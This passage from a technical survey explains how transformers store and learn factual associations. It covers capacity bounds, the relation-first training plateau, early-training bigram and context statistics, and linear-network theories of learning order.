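| Width of the residual stream | $d$ at least $R$ and at least $D$ | $d$ can be far smaller |
| To store the facts | no further condition | $md$ at least $SR$, and $m$ at least the number of facts that share an answer |

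If there are more subjects than relations, and $D$ is no larger than $R$, both constructions need parameters roughly in proportion to the number of facts. With larger answer sets, the first construction needs more, because the votes for all $D$ answers must fit into one vector of width $d$. For 10,000 subjects, 100 relations and 1,000 answers per relation, which makes a million facts, the first construction needs on the order of ten million parameters, while the feed-forward layer needs about a million.

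The logarithmic factors are large. In the attention-only theorem, $d$ must exceed $\max(R, D)$ times the sixth power of a logarithm, and that power is over four million for the experiment below. The theorems describe how the required size grows, but they can't be used to determine how large a particular model should be.

### Trading attention for feed-forward parameters

Trained models use their parameters much more efficiently. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes on random sets of facts and searched for the largest set each could recall with 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, regardless of which part of the model contained those parameters.

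They then fixed the task at 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight answers per relation, which makes 1,024 facts, and varied the sizes of the attention and feed-forward parts separately. A model with fewer parameters in one part could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if it had more in the other. But accuracy fell when attention became too small, however large the feed-forward layer was. The table predicts this, since a feed-forward layer can't look up a pair it hasn't received from attention.

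The experiment shows how much the models can store, but not whether they store it as the constructions do. Studies of language models provide some evidence on this. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined prompts of the form "… plays the sport of" and found heads that attend mainly to the subject, heads that attend mainly to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, and mixed heads that do both. Their contributions add up, much like the votes in the voting construction. Some heads also retrieve facts about the subject that are unrelated to the question, which the paper calls misfiring. In the voting construction, the head that finds the subject retrieves such unrelated facts on every prompt, the other subject heads contribute nothing, and there are no mixed heads. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that pretrained feed-forward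 layers behave much like an associative memory that the paper constructs by hand for a related task.

### Why the relation comes first

To analyse training, Nichani and colleagues dropped the feed-forward layer and the softmax inside attention, and made the embeddings orthogonal. The score of answer $a$ is then a plain sum over the tokens in the sequence,

$$\xi_a = \sum_t k(z_t)\, v(a, z_t),$$

where $k(z)$ is the attention that token $z$ receives and $v(a,z)$ is how far it raises answer $a$. All these weights start small, with every $k(z)$ larger than the $v(a,z)$. For a subject or relation $z$ that occurs with frequency $p(z)$, gradient flow gives

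$$\dot v(a,z) = p(z)\,k(z)\,\big[p(a|z) - \bar p(a|z)\big], \qquad \dot k(z) = p(z)\sum_a v(a,z)\,\big[p(a|z) - \bar p(a|z)\big].$$

Here $p(a|z)$ is the true frequency of answer $a$ in sequences that contain $z$, and $\bar p(a|z)$ is the model's average prediction in those sequences. Each weight's growth depends on the other weight, so growth is slow at first and then exponential.

The rate follows from the two equations. At the start the model gives every answer the same probability, so the brackets for a given $z$ form a fixed vector. Call its length $\lVert g_z \rVert$. Then $k(z)$ and the part of $v(\cdot, z)$ that points along this vector drive each other at the rate $\lambda_z = p(z)\,\lVert g_z\rVert$. If all facts are equally common, and so are the answers to each relation, then a relation has frequency $1/R$ and spreads its probability over $D$ answers, which gives a vector of length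 about $1/\sqrt D$. A subject has frequency $1/S$ and $R$ answers, for a length of about $1/\sqrt R$. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{\lambda_r}{\lambda_s} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{RD}} .$$

With many subjects and few relations, the model sees "capital" far more often than "France", and its weights for "capital" are the first to grow rapidly. If every fact has its own answer, $D = S$ and the ratio becomes $\sqrt{S/R}$. This agrees with *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the learning times differ by this factor, up to logarithms, and that an idealised version of the optimiser Muon reduces the factor to about 1.

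Learning the relations does not make the model learn the subjects faster. Sequences about France contain many different relations, so even when the model knows which answers go with each relation, its average prediction over those sequences is still spread evenly over all answers. The brackets for "France" therefore keep their initial values, and its weights keep growing at the same slow rate.

Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient flow eventually brings the loss to zero, so the model does learn the facts. Training can stop only when the brackets vanish. Then, as in the voting, the brackets for "France" rule out every answer that isn't about France, and those for "capital" rule out everything that isn't a capital. The proof also shows that attention to a token can't die out. The difference $k(z)^2 - \sum_a v(a,z)^2$ never changes during training, and $k(z)$ starts just large enough to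 make it positive, so $k(z)$ can never fall to zero.

### A random capital for France

In one experiment, Nichani and colleagues used 16 subjects, 4 relations and $D = 8$, which gives $4 \times 8 = 32$ possible answers. The exact rates are then 0.077 for a relation and 0.029 for a subject. All weights started at $10^{-5}$. When a relation's attention weight reached 0.1, a subject's was only about 0.0002. Scores are products of two weights, so the relation then had about 200,000 times as much influence on the prediction as the subject.

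The loss therefore falls in two steps, starting at $\log|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers, and pausing at $\log D$. The relation-only loss in the table counts any answer of the right type as correct, and the subject-only loss counts any answer that is true of the subject. These values hold if all answers are equally common.

| Stage | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Relation-only loss | Subject-only loss |
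|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/32 | $\log 32 = 3.47$ | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Plateau | 1/8 | $\log 8 = 2.08$ | 0 | 2.08 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When asked for the capital of France during the plateau, the model outputs a random country's capital. Nichani and colleagues call this a hallucination stage because the answer is plausible but wrong. They saw the same plateau with an ordinary softmax head and random embeddings.

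Their theorem about the plateau does not cover this experiment. It requires $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$, which is 128 subjects for these values of $R$ and $D$, and they used 16. The proof uses a crude upper bound on how fast the subject weights can grow, and the plateau evidently appears with far fewer subjects than the theorem requires. They warn that the intermediate stage may look different when subjects do not far outnumber relations.

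### How far this explains hallucination

The best evidence that larger models go through the same stage is in *How do language models learn facts?* by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025). They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on artificial biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the test sentences used wordings that the model had not seen for that person. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible without information about individuals, which corresponds to $\log D$ in the simpler task. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The rate formula also predicts this, since a subject's frequency is $1/S$.

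Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau slightly differently from Nichani and colleagues. They trained a reference model, then trained a new one from scratch while forcing it to use the reference model's attention patterns. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, because they put more weight on the words that identify the attribute than on the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the plateau lasts until the model forms a shared circuit that carries errors back to the names. The linear model of Nichani and colleagues instead has a separate attention weight for each subject, and each weight has to grow independently.

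If the circuit for each subject grows separately, a person mentioned a hundred times less often stays on the plateau a hundred times longer, and a finished language model would still be guessing by type for much of the world. If subjects share a circuit, training on frequently mentioned people can build it for rare ones too. The biography experiments favour a shared circuit. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared moderately more often than others. Training on a subset of people first also shortened it, and increased the number of facts the model had learned by the end. Rare people still took longest to learn after the plateau.

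Calling the plateau a hallucination is harder to defend if the word means being confidently wrong. A model that gives each of eight capitals a probability of 1/8 has not learned the answer, but it is well calibrated. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on people who were not in the training data and found that it gave overconfident wrong answers, though with less confidence than its answers about people in the training data. These errors appeared when the model began to learn about individuals, not during the plateau.

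The linear model cannot produce confident errors about an unseen subject. It never trains that subject's weights, so it would use only the relation and spread its probability over all capitals. When embeddings overlap, an unfamiliar name can partly activate the facts of similar names, and this interference seems a likelier source of confident errors. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes such interference in Hopfield-type networks, where two or more stored patterns can combine into a stable state that resembles them but matches none. This is an analogy, and nobody has yet traced a language model's false statement to such a state.

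Later training can introduce other errors. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network without attention behaved similarly, so the damage is probably in the feed-forward memories. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that language models can also absorb their own false statements during post-training. I therefore think the plateau is a good model of only one kind of error, in which a language model barely knows a subject and guesses an answer of the right type.

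### What gradient descent attains with limited data

The two constructions assume that someone who knows all the facts sets the weights, and the plateau theorem assumes infinite data and orthogonal embeddings. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of infinite data and orthogonal embeddings but studies a simpler task. Each sequence has $L$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of $V$, and a special trigger vector marks one of them. The model must output that token's partner under a fixed one-to-one map. There is no separate relation, so the plateau cannot arise. The embeddings are random, with $d$ smaller than $V$, and the model sees only $N$ training sequences.

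Training takes three gradient steps. As in the induction-head proof of Bietti and colleagues, the value matrix first learns weak associations from an average of the sequence, and attention then learns from those associations. Here, it learns to look for the trigger. The third step rewrites the value matrix now that attention picks out the right token. Success depends on the second step. The first step's associations have a strength of only about $1/(VL)$, and uniform attention reduces the signal by another factor of $L$. The training signal for attention is therefore about $1/(VL^2)$, and it has to exceed the noise from finite data and overlapping embeddings.

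For a model without a feed-forward layer, this succeeds when, up to logarithms,

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\Big\{ V,\; \frac{V^{2/3} L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}} \Big\}.$$

The first term is the capacity limit of any such matrix. The second is the extra requirement from having to learn the filter. When $N$ is close to $V$, which is about the smallest $N$ that shows the model every token, this extra requirement disappears as long as $L$ stays below roughly $V^{5/8}$, or about 300 for a vocabulary of 10,000. Gradient descent then needs only as many parameters as the best construction and hardly more data than the minimum.

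Longer sequences require more parameters or more data. At $L = 1{,}000$ and the same vocabulary, the formula requires about 20 times as many parameters as the construction, or else ten times as much data. When $L$ is as large as $V$ and data are scarce, $d$ has to be about as large as $V$, which removes the advantage of overlapping embeddings. Sequence length does not appear in the size conditions of Nichani and colleagues because their key-query matrices filter perfectly from the start.

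The measurements agree fairly well with the theory. With $L$ proportional to $V$, the number of parameters needed grew as $V^{2.02}$ when $N$ was about $V \log V$, against a predicted $V^2$. When $N$ was increased to $V^{1.5}$, the number grew as $V^{1.42}$, against a predicted $V^{1.32}$.

A feed-forward layer allows a smaller $d$. In the range that Vural and colleagues could test, long sequences require $d$ to be at least about $VL^2/(N\sqrt m)$. Quadrupling the layer's width $m$ therefore halves the necessary $d$ but doubles the parameter count.

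Stopping after three steps accounts for some of this extra requirement. When Vural and colleagues trained the attention-only model with Adam for 16 passes over the same data, the parameter count needed for long sequences fell to nearly the optimal rate, and smaller batches helped further. Longer sequences still required larger models at every stage of training. They also prove a lower bound for methods that access the data only through noisy versions of the untrained model's attention outputs. This bound never exceeds about $V$ samples, so a better training method might avoid most of the extra requirement.

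## Which statistics of the text do the weights contain early in training?

The training proofs described so far use artificial tasks because a researcher can write down the right associations for them in advance, which nobody can do for ordinary text. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary text and calculates what the first gradient steps add to each matrix. The sum for each matrix is given by a formula built from counts of which words occur next to each other or earlier in the same passage.

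### One number for each pair of tokens

Their model represents token $i$ by a one-hot vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The residual stream is therefore as wide as the vocabulary, which has $N$ tokens. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, the model computes

$$h^{(0)} = X, \qquad h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + A^{(l)}\, h^{(l-1)}\, W_V^{(l)}, \qquad \text{scores} = h^{(L)}\, W_{\text{out}} .$$

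Here $A^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, which are computed from a key-query matrix $W_{KQ}^{(l)}$ and a learned score for each distance between positions. The value matrix $W_V^{(l)}$ corresponds to the output-value matrix in a standard transformer, and the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ replaces the unembedding. Tokens are row vectors, so a matrix's rows correspond to inputs and its columns to outputs. One-hot vectors are orthogonal, so tokens don't interfere with each other, and entry $(i,j)$ of a matrix is the strength of the association from $i$ to $j$.

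This model lacks a standard transformer's feed-forward layers, normalisation, multiple heads per layer, and learned embeddings much narrower than the vocabulary. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small batches, usually with Adam. But all the matrices train together from the start, and the data can be any text.

### Three matrices of word statistics

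The centred bigram matrix is

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j|i) - \frac{P(i)}{N},$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $P(j|i)$ is how often $j$ directly follows it. The second term is what a model that guesses uniformly would predict, so each row adds up to zero. This is the gradient from the first lemma of Bietti and colleagues, with every predicted probability set to $1/N$.

The interchangeability matrix is $\Sigma = \bar B^\top \bar B$. Without the centring terms, its entries are

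$$\Sigma_{ij} \approx \sum_k P(k,i)\,P(k,j),$$

where $P(k,i)$ is the share of adjacent pairs that consist of $k$ followed by $i$. The entry is large if $i$ and $j$ are common and tend to come after the same words, as nouns do after "the".

The context matrix records which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text:

$$\bar\Phi_{ij} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1t\sum_{m=1}^{t} P(x_{t+1} = i,\; x_m = j) \;-\; \mu_j .$$

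Row $i$ corresponds to the later token and column $j$ to the earlier one. The factor $1/t$ comes from uniform attention, and $\mu_j$ makes each column sum to zero.

Take a corpus of two sentences, "the fish can swim" and "the bird can fly". With the tokens in the order the, fish, bird, can, swim, fly, the three matrices are

$$36\,\bar B = \begin{pmatrix} -2&4&4&-2&-2&-2\\ -1&-1&-1&5&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&-1&5&-1&-1\\ -2&-2&-2&-2&4&4\\ 0&0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix},$$

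$$1296\,\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10&-2&-2&-2&-2&-2\\ -2&22&22&-14&-14&-14\\ -2&22&22&-14&-14&-14\\ -2&-14&-14&58&-14&-14\\ -2&-14&-14&-14&22&22\\ -2&-14&-14&-14&22&22 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$216\,\bar\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} -22&-5&-5&-4&0&0\\ 14&-5&-5&-4&0&0\\ 14&-5&-5&-4&0&0\\ 14&13&13&-4&0&0\\ -10&7&-5&8&0&0\\ -10&-5&7&8&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bigram matrix has positive entries only for pairs that occur, such as "fish can". The interchangeability matrix groups "fish" with "bird", because "the" precedes both, and "swim" with "fly", because "can" precedes both. Only the context matrix links "swim" to "fish" (an entry of 7) and not to "bird" (an entry of −5).

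### How the matrices grow

If all weights start at zero, the model initially predicts every token with probability $1/N$, and the first gradient step, of size $\eta$, sets $W_{\text{out}} = \eta\bar B$. The value matrix first changes in the second step and the key-query matrix in the third. This order, from the output backward, is the same as in the induction-head proof of Bietti and colleagues.

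Im and colleagues keep only the largest term of each gradient while the weights are small. After $s$ steps this gives

$$W_{\text{out}} \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad W_V^{(l)} \approx \binom s2 \eta^2\, \bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top, \qquad W_{KQ}^{(l)} \approx \Big[3\binom s4 + 2\binom s3\Big]\eta^4\, \bar Q .$$

For many small steps, only the training time $\tau = s\eta$ matters, and the three coefficients become $\tau$, $\tau^2/2$ and $\tau^4/8$. The gradient for the value matrix is proportional to the coefficient of $W_{\text{out}}$, which is $\tau$, and integrates to $\tau^2/2$. The gradient for the key-query matrix is proportional to the product of the output and value coefficients, $\tau \times \tau^2/2$, and integrates to $\tau^4/8$. Doubling the training time therefore doubles the output matrix but multiplies the value matrix by 4 and the key-query matrix by 16. The scores for distances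 grow at the same rate as the key-query matrix.

The matrix $\bar Q$ measures which tokens are worth attending to. When the model is at token $x_t$ and the next token is $y$, attending to an earlier token $x_m$ changes the score of $y$ in proportion to $(\Sigma\bar\Phi)_{y,x_m}$, because the value and output matrices together map $x_m$ to the scores through $\bar\Phi^\top\Sigma$. To compute $\bar Q$, we subtract the average of this quantity over all the positions the model can attend to, divide the difference by $t$, add the result to the entry for the pair $(x_t, x_m)$, and average over the corpus.

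At the step from "can" to "swim" in the small corpus, attending to "the", "fish" and "can" changes the score of "swim" by −984, 12 and 528, up to a common factor. After subtracting the average, these values are −836, 160 and 676. The query "can" therefore begins to attend less to "the", a little more to "fish", and more still to itself.

At leading order, though, the model still cannot predict that fish swim and birds fly. The columns of $\bar B$ for "swim" and "fly" are identical, so $W_{\text{out}}$ gives both words the same score for any input vector. The value matrix contains the context matrix only after multiplication by the bigram matrix, which removes the difference between the two words. In a real corpus, two words rarely have exactly the same predecessors, so part of the difference remains. But an association can be present in $\bar\Phi$ and still have little or no effect on early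 predictions.

### How long the approximation provably lasts

The theorem covers models with $L \le \sqrt T/4$ layers, $T \ge 60$ and $N \ge 500$, for

$$s \le \frac1\eta \min\Big(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\; \frac{1}{12L}\Big)$$

steps. It bounds the Frobenius norm of the error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bound is $3\tau^2$ for the output matrix, $12\tau^3$ for each value matrix and $13\,T\tau^5$ for each key-query matrix.

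With $L = 3$, $T = 200$ and $\eta = 0.005$, the values in the paper's main experiment, the limit is five steps. By then the matrices look like this:

| Matrix | Content | Coefficient | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $\bar B$ | 0.025 | 0.0019 |
| Value | $\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$ | 0.00025 | 0.00019 |
| Key-query | $\bar Q$ | 0.00000002 | 0.000025 |

The coefficient of the output matrix is 100 times that of the value matrix and about a million times that of the key-query matrix. Attention is still effectively uniform.

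In the last row, the bound on the key-query error is over a thousand times larger than the coefficient, while the norm of $\bar Q$ is at most about 5. The theorem therefore does not rule out a key-query matrix very different from $\bar Q$ after five steps. The bound becomes informative with a much smaller step size and weights that start at exactly zero. The version of the theorem for random starting weights requires $\eta \ge 1/T$, and under that condition its bound is never informative. The other two bounds are tighter, but they must be compared with the coefficient times the norm of the matrix of statistics, which is well below 1 for varied text.

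The random starting weights must also be extremely small. For the experiment's settings and a vocabulary of 3,000, the theorem requires a standard deviation of at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ per weight, whereas 0.02 is common in practice. The condition on depth is also strict, since a 24-layer model would need sequences of at least 9,216 tokens.

### Why all the layers start out alike

The formulas for $W_V^{(l)}$ and $W_{KQ}^{(l)}$ do not depend on the layer $l$. While the value matrices are small, each layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so every layer receives nearly the same one-hot vectors. In the proof, no vector in the stream moves further than $\tau/4$ from its starting point. The gradient passes back through the layers almost unchanged for the same reason. Every layer therefore has nearly the same input and error signal, and learns nearly the same weights.

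In Bietti and colleagues' induction-head proof, the second layer's attention learned before the first layer's. The value maps in that model were random, fixed and of ordinary size, so the second layer could read a remapped copy of earlier tokens from the start. Here the model has to learn the value maps from values near zero, and attention in all layers starts learning at the same time.

### How well the formulas match trained weights

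Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using only stories made up of the 3,000 most common words. They used 65,536 sequences in batches of 2,048, so one pass over the data took 32 steps. At regular intervals, they measured the cosine similarity between each trained matrix and its formula, which is 1 if the two are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

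With a step size of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes, or 3,200 steps. With a step size of 0.05, for which the theorem does not cover even one step, the similarity for every matrix was still above 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35. The formulas evidently describe the weights for far longer than the proof guarantees. All 100 passes of the slower run cover the same training time $\tau$ as the first ten passes of the faster one, so the two runs differ less than they seem to.

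Cosine similarity is unaffected by size, so these results support the content of the formulas but do not test the growth rates. It also depends mostly on the largest entries, which belong to common words, so the fit for rare words could be much worse.

The strongest entries in the three matrices of statistics are mostly easy to interpret. In the bigram matrix, the strongest entries for "red" include "ball", "car" and "truck". In the interchangeability matrix, those for "happy" include "sad", "excited" and "scared", and in the context matrix, those for "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "water". Im and colleagues selected these examples from the 30 strongest entries for each word.

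They also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model trained at the higher rate:

| Component removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| One key-query matrix | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| One value matrix | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

Removing the bigram component from the output matrix makes the model predict worse than uniform guessing, but removing the component that makes up most of a key-query matrix has almost no effect. So even after 3,200 steps, the content-based attention that the theory describes contributes very little to the model's predictions.

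### The test on Pythia

Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, as well as feed-forward layers, so researchers cannot read token associations directly from its weights. Im and colleagues instead fed the model each token in its vocabulary on its own and recorded every layer's input and output vectors. From these they calculated which tokens each layer represents similarly, and which tokens its average key-query matrix treats similarly. They compared both patterns with the ones their formulas predict from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

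Early in training, the agreement was very strong in every layer for the token representations and in every layer except the first for attention. The weights later drifted from the predictions, starting in the lower layers. Statistics from a second web collection, FineWeb, gave similar results. Pythia was trained on neither collection, so the test shows that its early weights reflect general statistics of English text. Because the test used one-token inputs, it cannot show how the model uses context.

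Leaving out a layer's feed-forward output changed the token representations noticeably only in the first layer. Im and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward layers may do a similar job to the value matrix in their theory. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for a small set of weights that predicts bigrams when all other weights outside the embeddings and normalisation are zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with true bigram surprisals (negative log-probabilities). More of these weights were in the first feed-forward layer than in any other. So the bigram matrix seems to be largely in the feed-forward layers, which the theory's model lacks, rather than in the output matrix, where the theory places it.

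These bigram weights persist long after the full model has stopped predicting mainly from bigrams, and removing them from a fully trained model makes its predictions much worse. They become harder to isolate, with the best 500,000 weights reaching an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training. The search also finds subnetworks in untrained models, though with lower correlations, so finding one does not by itself show that the model has learned bigrams.

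### What the models predict in this phase

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) gives independent evidence about which statistics come first, based on the behaviour of more than 1,400 checkpoints. It compares the probability each model gave to a word with the word's overall frequency, its probability given the preceding one to four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. These measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. Predictions matched word frequency best at first, then bigrams, then longer sequences.

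Similarity to the context began to correlate with the predictions within the first 10 to 100 steps, roughly as expected if the context matrix enters the weights early. But one of the two similarity measures also correlates strongly with word frequency, so frequency may explain part of this result.

Im and colleagues' formulas don't include the first stage of training, in which word frequency dominates. With one-hot inputs, each word has its own row in the output matrix, so learning what follows one word doesn't change the predictions after another. Real embeddings overlap, so a model can learn a general preference for common words from every position at once, which is probably why it learns this preference first.

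Michaelov and colleagues saw the same sequence in Mamba and RWKV models, which do not use standard attention. The sequence may therefore depend more on the text and the training objective than on the transformer's structure. In the theory, too, the bigram matrix comes from the loss and the direct path to the output, and does not require attention.

### How layers and heads become different

The theory keeps only the leading terms and leaves out those that describe induction heads and the feedback between matrices that makes the loss drop suddenly. The leading terms can't describe an induction head because they give both of its layers the same weights and treat the first layer's output as negligible.

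The Pythia comparison stops too early to show the change. Im and colleagues plot checkpoints up to step 512, but *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined. The individual heads in the comparison had already begun to differ by step 512. The differences grew fastest in layer 13, the only middle layer examined in this much detail.

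*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of a small language model into stages. The model learns bigrams first, then common longer sequences. During this second stage, the heads that will later form the induction circuit begin to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs show any sign of induction. The leading terms leave out this interaction between layers.

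Heads within one layer also have to learn different attention patterns. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a model has to predict each token from the two before it. Its two first-layer heads both attend uniformly at first, and then both attend to the previous token. One of them switches to the token two positions back only at the end. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, also found that all heads in a related task first learned the most useful pattern, and different heads later learned the remaining patterns.

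The timing of specialisation affects the finished model. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 270 million parameters. They cut the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper half of its layers to a quarter of its normal value until the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token. This reduced the final perplexity from 26.8 to 26.3, and the model needed 13% fewer tokens to reach the normally trained model's final loss. Halving the learning rate of the whole model raised the perplexity to 31.4.

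In the ordinary model, the upper layers already depended on sharp attention patterns while the lower layers were still changing. Disabling the upper query and key matrices after 3% of training raised perplexity by 82 in the ordinary model, compared with 0.35 in the modified model. The problem nearly disappeared with gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two projections of the input and write less into the residual stream early in training. A theory that has no feed-forward layers and in which all layers learn the same content at the same rate could not have predicted either result.

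## Why are some associations learned before others?

In the first steps of training, the output matrix is a fixed table of bigram statistics multiplied by the training time, so all its associations grow in the same proportion. Growth soon becomes uneven, and models learn some distinctions long before others. A theory of linear networks that predates the transformer gives one reason, which is that the strongest singular patterns of the data grow first when a model stores its associations in the product of two matrices.

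### One curve for each singular pattern

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a two-layer linear network, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, trained by gradient flow on the squared error. If the inputs are orthonormal, training depends on the data only through the sum of the outer products $y x^\top$ of each target with its input. This matrix has the SVD $M = \sum_r s_r\, a_r b_r^\top$.

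Suppose that the weights start out aligned with $M$, so that each pattern has its own direction in the hidden layer. The patterns then do not affect one another. If a pattern with singular value $s$ has strength $p$ in $W_1$ and $q$ in $W_2$, gradient flow gives

$$\dot p = q\,(s - pq), \qquad \dot q = p\,(s - pq).$$

The difference $p^2 - q^2$ never changes, so $p$ and $q$ stay nearly equal if both start small. The pattern's strength in the whole network is $u = pq$, and it grows at the rate

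$$\frac{du}{dt} = (p^2 + q^2)(s - u) = 2u\,(s - u).$$

While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2s$, and it levels off as it approaches $s$. To solve the equation, divide both sides by $u(s-u)$ and integrate. This gives $\ln\frac{u}{s-u} = 2st + \text{constant}$, and therefore

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting strength. This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at $t = \ln(s/u_0 - 1)/(2s)$. Apart from the logarithm, a pattern with twice the singular value takes half the time.

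A single matrix trained on the same loss, by contrast, learns every pattern at the same relative rate. Its gradient flow is $\dot W = M - W$, so a pattern with singular value $s$ that starts from zero has strength $u = s\,(1 - e^{-t})$ and reaches half its final strength at $t = \ln 2$, whatever the value of $s$. The order therefore comes from the factorisation into two matrices, because each factor's growth depends on the size of the other. The same dependence produced the plateau and sudden drop in the product of three numbers.

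Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this result to explain how people acquire concepts. Their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. For a version that is easy to solve by hand, let all four grow, let the two animals move, let the two plants have roots, and give each item one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. With $u_0 = 0.001$, the patterns reach half strength at these times:

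| Pattern | Singular value | Two matrices | One matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.69 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |

Learning in stages also produces temporary errors. The correct score for a salmon's ability to fly is zero, the sum of 0.25 from the first pattern, 0.25 from the second and $-0.5$ from the third. The network learns the two positive parts first, so the score rises to about 0.38 before falling back. For a while, the network has learned that animals differ from plants and that some animals fly, but not which ones. With a single matrix, the three parts cancel throughout training.

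Saxe and colleagues also proved that when features evolve along a branching tree, broader distinctions have larger singular values. This order depends on the data, however. If middle-level categories, such as birds and fish, differ strongly enough from each other, the distinctions between them have the largest singular values and the network learns them first.

The claim that a single matrix has no order also needs qualifying, because it holds only if all inputs are equally common. *Position* (2025), which argues for solving linear networks first to understand how more complex ones train, shows that in general weight $i$ reaches the fraction $1 - e^{-\mathbb E[x_i^2]\,t}$ of its target at time $t$. For one-hot token inputs, $\mathbb E[x_i^2]$ is the token's frequency. A single matrix therefore learns about common tokens first, as it did with "New York" and "Hong Kong", but the strength of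 an association does not affect the timing.

If the hidden layer has only $k$ units, the only stable end point in the analysis of Saxe and colleagues contains the $k$ patterns with the largest singular values. Their predicted curves were a reasonable approximation, with some delay, to simulations on 32 inputs that started from small random weights instead of aligned ones. This held for linear networks and for networks with a non-linear layer, though they warn that the non-linear result probably depends on the task. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) restates the learning order as a baseline for Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal and so may change the order.

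### From living things to next tokens

To apply this theory to a language model, we need a matrix to play the part of $M$. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table of which words can follow which contexts. It has a row for each of the $N$ tokens and a column for each distinct context in the training data. The entry $S_{zj}$ is 1 if token $z$ ever follows context $j$, and 0 otherwise. The centred support matrix subtracts the average of each column:

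$$\tilde S_{zj} = S_{zj} - \frac{n_j}{N},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of different tokens that follow context $j$. Centring loses nothing that matters to the predictions, because a softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores.

The living things fit this format if each property becomes a context, such as "The organism that flies is", and each item becomes a next token. All four items can follow "The organism that grows is", so centring turns that column into zeros and removes the pattern that all the items share. The other three patterns keep their singular values of 1.73, 1 and 1.

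Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) explain why trained embeddings should approach the SVD of this matrix in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They replace everything below the unembedding with one freely adjustable vector $h_j$ per context. The scores then form a matrix $L = WH$, where the rows of $W$ are the unembeddings and the columns of $H$ are the context vectors. They minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the squared size of $W$ and $H$, and let the penalty shrink to zero. This limit stands in for very long training.

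To reach the lowest possible loss, the model has to give probability zero to every token that never follows a context, so the gap between the scores of possible and impossible tokens must grow without limit. The gaps among the possible tokens only have to match the logarithms of their probability ratios, which are finite. As the scores grow, these finite gaps become negligible in comparison, and the direction of $L$ comes to depend only on which tokens can follow each context, not on how often they do.

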